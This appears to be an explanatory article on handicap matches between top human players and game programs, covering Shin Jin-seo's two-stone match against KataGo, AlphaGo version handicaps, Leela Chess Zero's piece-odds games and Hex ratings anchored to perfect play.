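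In the second game, Shin steered KataGo into a joseki, a standard corner sequence, that he had memorised. It ran for more than 50 moves, settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had planned to avoid fighting, but he cut a large white group in two with his 102nd move and came out ahead. In the third game he concentrated on securing territory and was never in serious trouble.

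KataGo lost the match but gained an average of about 23 points a game, more than the handicap was worth. Most of that came from the first game, in which Shin was losing and had to take risks, so the average doesn't show how he would do without a handicap. The small gains in the other two games don't show this either. Morse explained that Shin was deliberately giving up points to simplify the position, which is safe only when a player is ahead. Morse doubted that a game without komi would be close, even though Shin lost just seven points in the third game.

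### Why 99% was not Shin's chance of winning

The broadcast gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start, but he lost the first game. If his chance had really been 99% in each of the three games, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing at least one.

International Business Times attributes the figure to unnamed "broadcast win-probability models", which were probably KataGo itself. The same article calls KataGo a common tool for broadcast analysis, and Morse said that broadcasters who show a win-probability bar usually take the numbers from KataGo.

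KataGo's network learns these probabilities by predicting which side won from positions in games between copies of itself. A figure of 99% for Black therefore means that KataGo, playing Black from that position, would beat KataGo playing White about 99 times in 100. The figure is for two equally strong players who both choose moves as KataGo does.

Shin isn't as strong as KataGo, so the figure overstated his chances. Results with FineArt, a Chinese program that plays professionals online, suggest how large the error can be. According to Morse, professionals win about 10% of their games when FineArt gives them two stones, and the very best win slightly more. Their starting position is essentially the same as Shin's. Those games are casual, with one minute a move, so they may understate what a well-prepared player could do in five hours.

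The estimates made during the games have the same problem. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin's estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99% in the game he lost and dipped to 89% in the second game, which he won. A better estimate would come from finding many positions in games between people and programs where KataGo gives the person a 99% chance of winning, and counting how often the person won.

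KataGo has a handicap mode that drops the assumption that both players are equally strong. According to Morse, its developers trained it for this mode by having a version that searched many continuations play one that searched few. In this mode, KataGo plays as if it can search further ahead than its opponent and chooses complicated moves that a weaker player is likely to misjudge. The organisers left the mode off. Shin noticed the effect, remarking after the match that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

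### What three games can rule out

Before the match, some analysts thought a top professional might need six stones for an even game. The result is good evidence against that, at least for KataGo with these settings, because a player who needs six stones should rarely win with two. Even with a 5% chance of winning each game, Shin would have won at least two of the three less than 1% of the time.

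The match can't show much more than that. Winning two games out of three is compatible with a true win rate from 9% to 99%. If Shin had only a 10% chance of winning each game, the same as an ordinary professional against FineArt, he would still have won the match about 3% of the time. With a 25% chance, he would have won it about 16% of the time. The fair handicap could therefore be three stones, two, or fewer.

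Shin told The Korea Times that he couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and he was reluctant to discuss changing the handicap for a rematch. Before the match, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with this handicap.

Changing the handicap after each game would have found the fair handicap more efficiently. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) explains that Lee Sedol won the first game of his December 2019 match against the Korean program HanDol with the smallest usual handicap, so the second was to be played on even terms. Over a long series, this procedure would settle around the handicap at which both sides win equally often. Shin may play more games, because Morse had heard that the sponsors plan a match every year. They may keep the two-stone handicap next time but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let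 it think during Shin's turns.

### Handicaps between AlphaGo versions

DeepMind had measured handicaps between its own programs nine years earlier. In May 2017 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told a conference in China that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. Silver warned that the same handicaps wouldn't necessarily apply against humans, according to Okun, who reported the talk for American Go players.

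If the figures were accurate, Master could have given Lee Sedol about three stones, since AlphaGo Lee had beaten him on even terms. In 2026, KataGo gave Shin two stones and lost. The two results don't contradict each other, because Shin is probably stronger than Lee was in 2016 and the 2026 match was short. But there are good reasons to think that handicaps between programs overstate how many stones a program could give a human.

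Professionals at the conference suggested that AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. If a move that wins by 20 points and one that wins by two look about equally safe, it may play either. An AlphaGo that starts with three extra stones may therefore give away most of its lead through moves it evaluates as harmless. A stronger version can then catch up as soon as one of those evaluations is wrong. Okun's example is Master's first game against Ke Jie, which Master won by only half a point.

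Shin also gave up points when he was ahead, but he got a simpler position in return. KataGo gives up fewer points when ahead than AlphaGo, because it also estimates the score and prefers to win by more. The self-play bias that affects ratings could distort these handicaps too.

The komi also changed between DeepMind's experiments. In the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi pointed out that White kept its komi of 7.5 points in the four-stone games from the first AlphaGo paper, which made them closer to three-stone games. The 2017 figures came from games without komi.

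pookpooi also tried to convert the stones into rating points. Master was about 1,100 points above AlphaGo Lee on DeepMind's chart, so each of the three stones seemed to be worth 366 points. With the ratings DeepMind later published, the figure is 373. But AlphaGo Lee was only 595 points above AlphaGo Fan, and the handicap was also three stones, so there a stone was worth just 198 points.

Part of the difference may be real, because a stone is worth more to players who make fewer mistakes. Self-play bias may also have inflated the gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind reported the handicaps in whole stones, so either could be off by half a stone.

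Suppose that two stones really is a fair handicap between Shin and KataGo. KataGo's lead in even games then depends on which conversion we use:

| Basis of the conversion | Points per stone | KataGo's lead over Shin | Shin's expected score in even games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee against AlphaGo Fan | 198 | About 400 | 9% |
| Figure for the KGS server given by pookpooi | 230 | 460 | 7% |
| Master against AlphaGo Lee | 373 | About 750 | 1% |
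| Two equal KataGos, 99% for Black | About 400 | About 800 | 1% |

The last row uses the broadcast estimate as a prediction for games between two copies of KataGo. If two stones let one copy score 99% against the other, they are worth about 800 Elo points between players of that strength. They are probably worth less to a human, who has more chances to lose the lead.

By the same conversions, AlphaGo Zero's lead of nearly 1,500 points over the best professionals would be worth 4 to 7.5 stones. No professional played it with a handicap, so nobody knows whether it could have given that many.

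### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one of its pieces. Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that began as the chess counterpart of Leela Zero. Its volunteers run versions on Lichess that always give odds. In the time controls below, 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

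| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time control | Leela's points against opponent's | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 3–7 | 30% |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 | 83% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
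| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 | 71% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, for Xiong's knight | 3+1 | 14–20 | 41% |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. In the games played at 3+2, however, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang. Taken literally, this means Leela improved by about 430 Elo points in nine months, but the estimate is based on only 16 games.

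The 430-point difference came with a change of network, not an equal improvement in Leela's ordinary chess. Navara played a standard network with a setting that makes it treat its opponent as weaker, while later opponents faced a network trained specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that this network trained by playing without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. It could therefore learn which complications people tend to get wrong. The unofficial match with Lenderman was an early test of this network. Komodo Dragon, another leading engine, had earlier scored only 7 points out of 21 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters at similar speeds.

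KataGo played the match in Seoul with its handicap mode switched off, so it was in roughly the same position as the Leela that lost to Navara. We don't know how much the mode would help against Shin, but the chess results suggest that a program can get much better at giving a handicap without much change in its strength in even games.

Time limits made a large difference. Liang scored 2.5 points in the four slower games of his match but only 2 points in the ten at 3+2. After Nakamura lost 14–2, Kaufman, who helps to run the odds bots, suggested in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that knight odds would be about fair for Nakamura at 10+5. A 14–2 score corresponds to a gap of 338 Elo points, and another forum member doubted that a few extra minutes could help Nakamura that much.

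The Jerusalem tournament provides some support for Kaufman. Leela started a rook down in 31 of the 38 games, and its opponents, many of them teenagers, had an average FIDE rating of 2,166. Leela's performance rating, the rating of a player expected to get the same results, was 2,321. In blitz at the same odds, its performance rating was 2,909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that classical time limits are worth about 600 points to strong humans.

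That figure is probably too high, because the blitz opponents were also much stronger, and Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents. In Jerusalem it was 2,417 against titled players and about 2,210 against the rest, calculated from the published totals. Leela is set to play as if its opponent were strong enough to score half the points, so it often accepts an early draw against a weaker player who would eventually have lost. Counting only the titled players reduces the difference between blitz and classical chess to about 490 points.

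Even a rook advantage was hard to convert into a win. Every winner in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Some players scored above 90% and still lost.

The 2026 queen-for-knight challenge shows how large a handicap Leela can overcome in fast games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. At the fastest time controls, Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organisers allowed slightly longer games. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2,700, eventually won the prize. The next-best player at 3+1, Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Because the prize went to whoever succeeded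 first, Xiong's winning score may slightly overstate his strength against Leela.

### Can odds be turned into rating points?

An engine's rating at odds is usually given as the rating of an opponent who would score 50% against it. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical games its engine has a FIDE rating of about 2,400 when it starts without a rook and 2,600 when it starts without a knight. Finding its rating in even games requires an estimate of what the missing piece is worth.

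Kaufman values the handicaps at about 3 pawns for a knight, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. Going from knight odds to rook odds therefore adds one pawn to the handicap, and it lowers the rating of an evenly matched opponent by 200 points. If each of the three pawns in the knight handicap is also worth 200 points, Leela would be rated about 3,200 with all its pieces. That is in the same range as the lower estimates obtained by converting engine ratings to FIDE's scale.

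The agreement is weak evidence, though. Both break-even ratings are round numbers, and the one for knight odds rests on very few classical games. The same method would put Leela at 2,900 if the real difference between them were 100 points, and at 3,500 if it were 300. Nakamura's results also suggest a difference of about 200 points between knight and rook odds, since his deficit shrank from 338 points to 130. But he had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, which made that handicap larger, and Kaufman mentions in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the bot's hardware had improved in the meantime.

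The number of rating points a missing piece is worth depends on how strong the players are. Beginners lose and win pieces throughout a game, so starting a knight ahead is only a modest advantage. Between two perfect players, the side with the extra knight would presumably win every time, and no finite number of rating points could describe that. Leela's opponents are somewhere between these extremes, and the knight's value also depends on how much time they have to think.

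The estimates also depend on which human rating scale is used. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the same 3+1 games gave the bot a performance rating of 2,582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2,614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2,860 on Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com.

The rating at which given odds make a fair game also changes as the bots improve. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that rook odds would be fair in rapid games for players with FIDE ratings between 2,300 and 2,500. By late 2025, Leela was beating top grandmasters at those odds in blitz. Faster games account for some of the difference, but much of the rest must come from Leela learning to play from losing positions. A conversion from odds to ratings that ignored these causes would attribute the whole difference to greater strength in even games.

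### Measuring from perfect play

A handicap measures the distance between a program and a human, while an absolute scale would measure each player's distance from perfect play. Jones's Hex ratings do this by fixing perfect play at zero. A program rated −50 would be expected to score 43% against a perfect player, and one rated −400, 9%.

Zero is the rating of perfect play, so no network can rate higher. Jones trained about 200 networks and found that ten times as much computing power added roughly 500 points, until the best networks levelled off at zero. In a 128-game match, his strongest networks scored about even with MoHex, which plays perfectly. An ordinary rating list has no fixed rating for perfect play, so a flat curve there could mean either that a program had become perfect or that its training had stalled.

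An even score against a perfect opponent is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. In Hex without the rule that lets the second player swap sides, the first player can always force a win, so two perfect players who take turns going first will each win half the games. When a perfect player goes second, every move loses against correct play, so nothing makes it prefer moves that make its opponent's win hard to find. A network could split such a match and still make mistakes against an opponent that, like Leela's odds network, has learned to set better traps.

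Chess and Go have no such anchor because nobody has solved them. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) explains that solving a game means finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible result whatever the opponent does. Most Go positions are far too complex for that. The paper could compare KataGo with exact answers only in endgame puzzles, where the players have already secured most of the board. Chess engines can look up perfect play only when few pieces remain.

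The computing power needed to reach perfect play rises quickly with the size of the board. In Hex, Jones found that adding one row and one column multiplied it by seven. Training for the nine-by-nine board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend held up to nineteen-by-nineteen, the size used for Go, training would take nearly 100,000 years on that card, and there would be no perfect opponent to check the result against.

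Go is difficult even on small boards. KataGo's developers publish a large book of openings for the nine-by-nine game, with an estimated winning chance for each move. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most main lines had stayed the same since the 2024 version but the estimates for some other moves had changed considerably, which would not have happened if the book had contained perfect play.

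Morse nevertheless believes that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play on the full-sized board. He pointed out that the best programs beat each other by tiny margins and that their mistakes often lose only a fraction of a point. If he is right, no future program could be much further ahead of Shin than KataGo already is. But the games could also be close because the programs share the same errors, such as the weakness with rings of stones, which can make KataGo lose an entire game. Morse's estimate allows for this only in part, because he was imagining a perfect player who doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses in advance.
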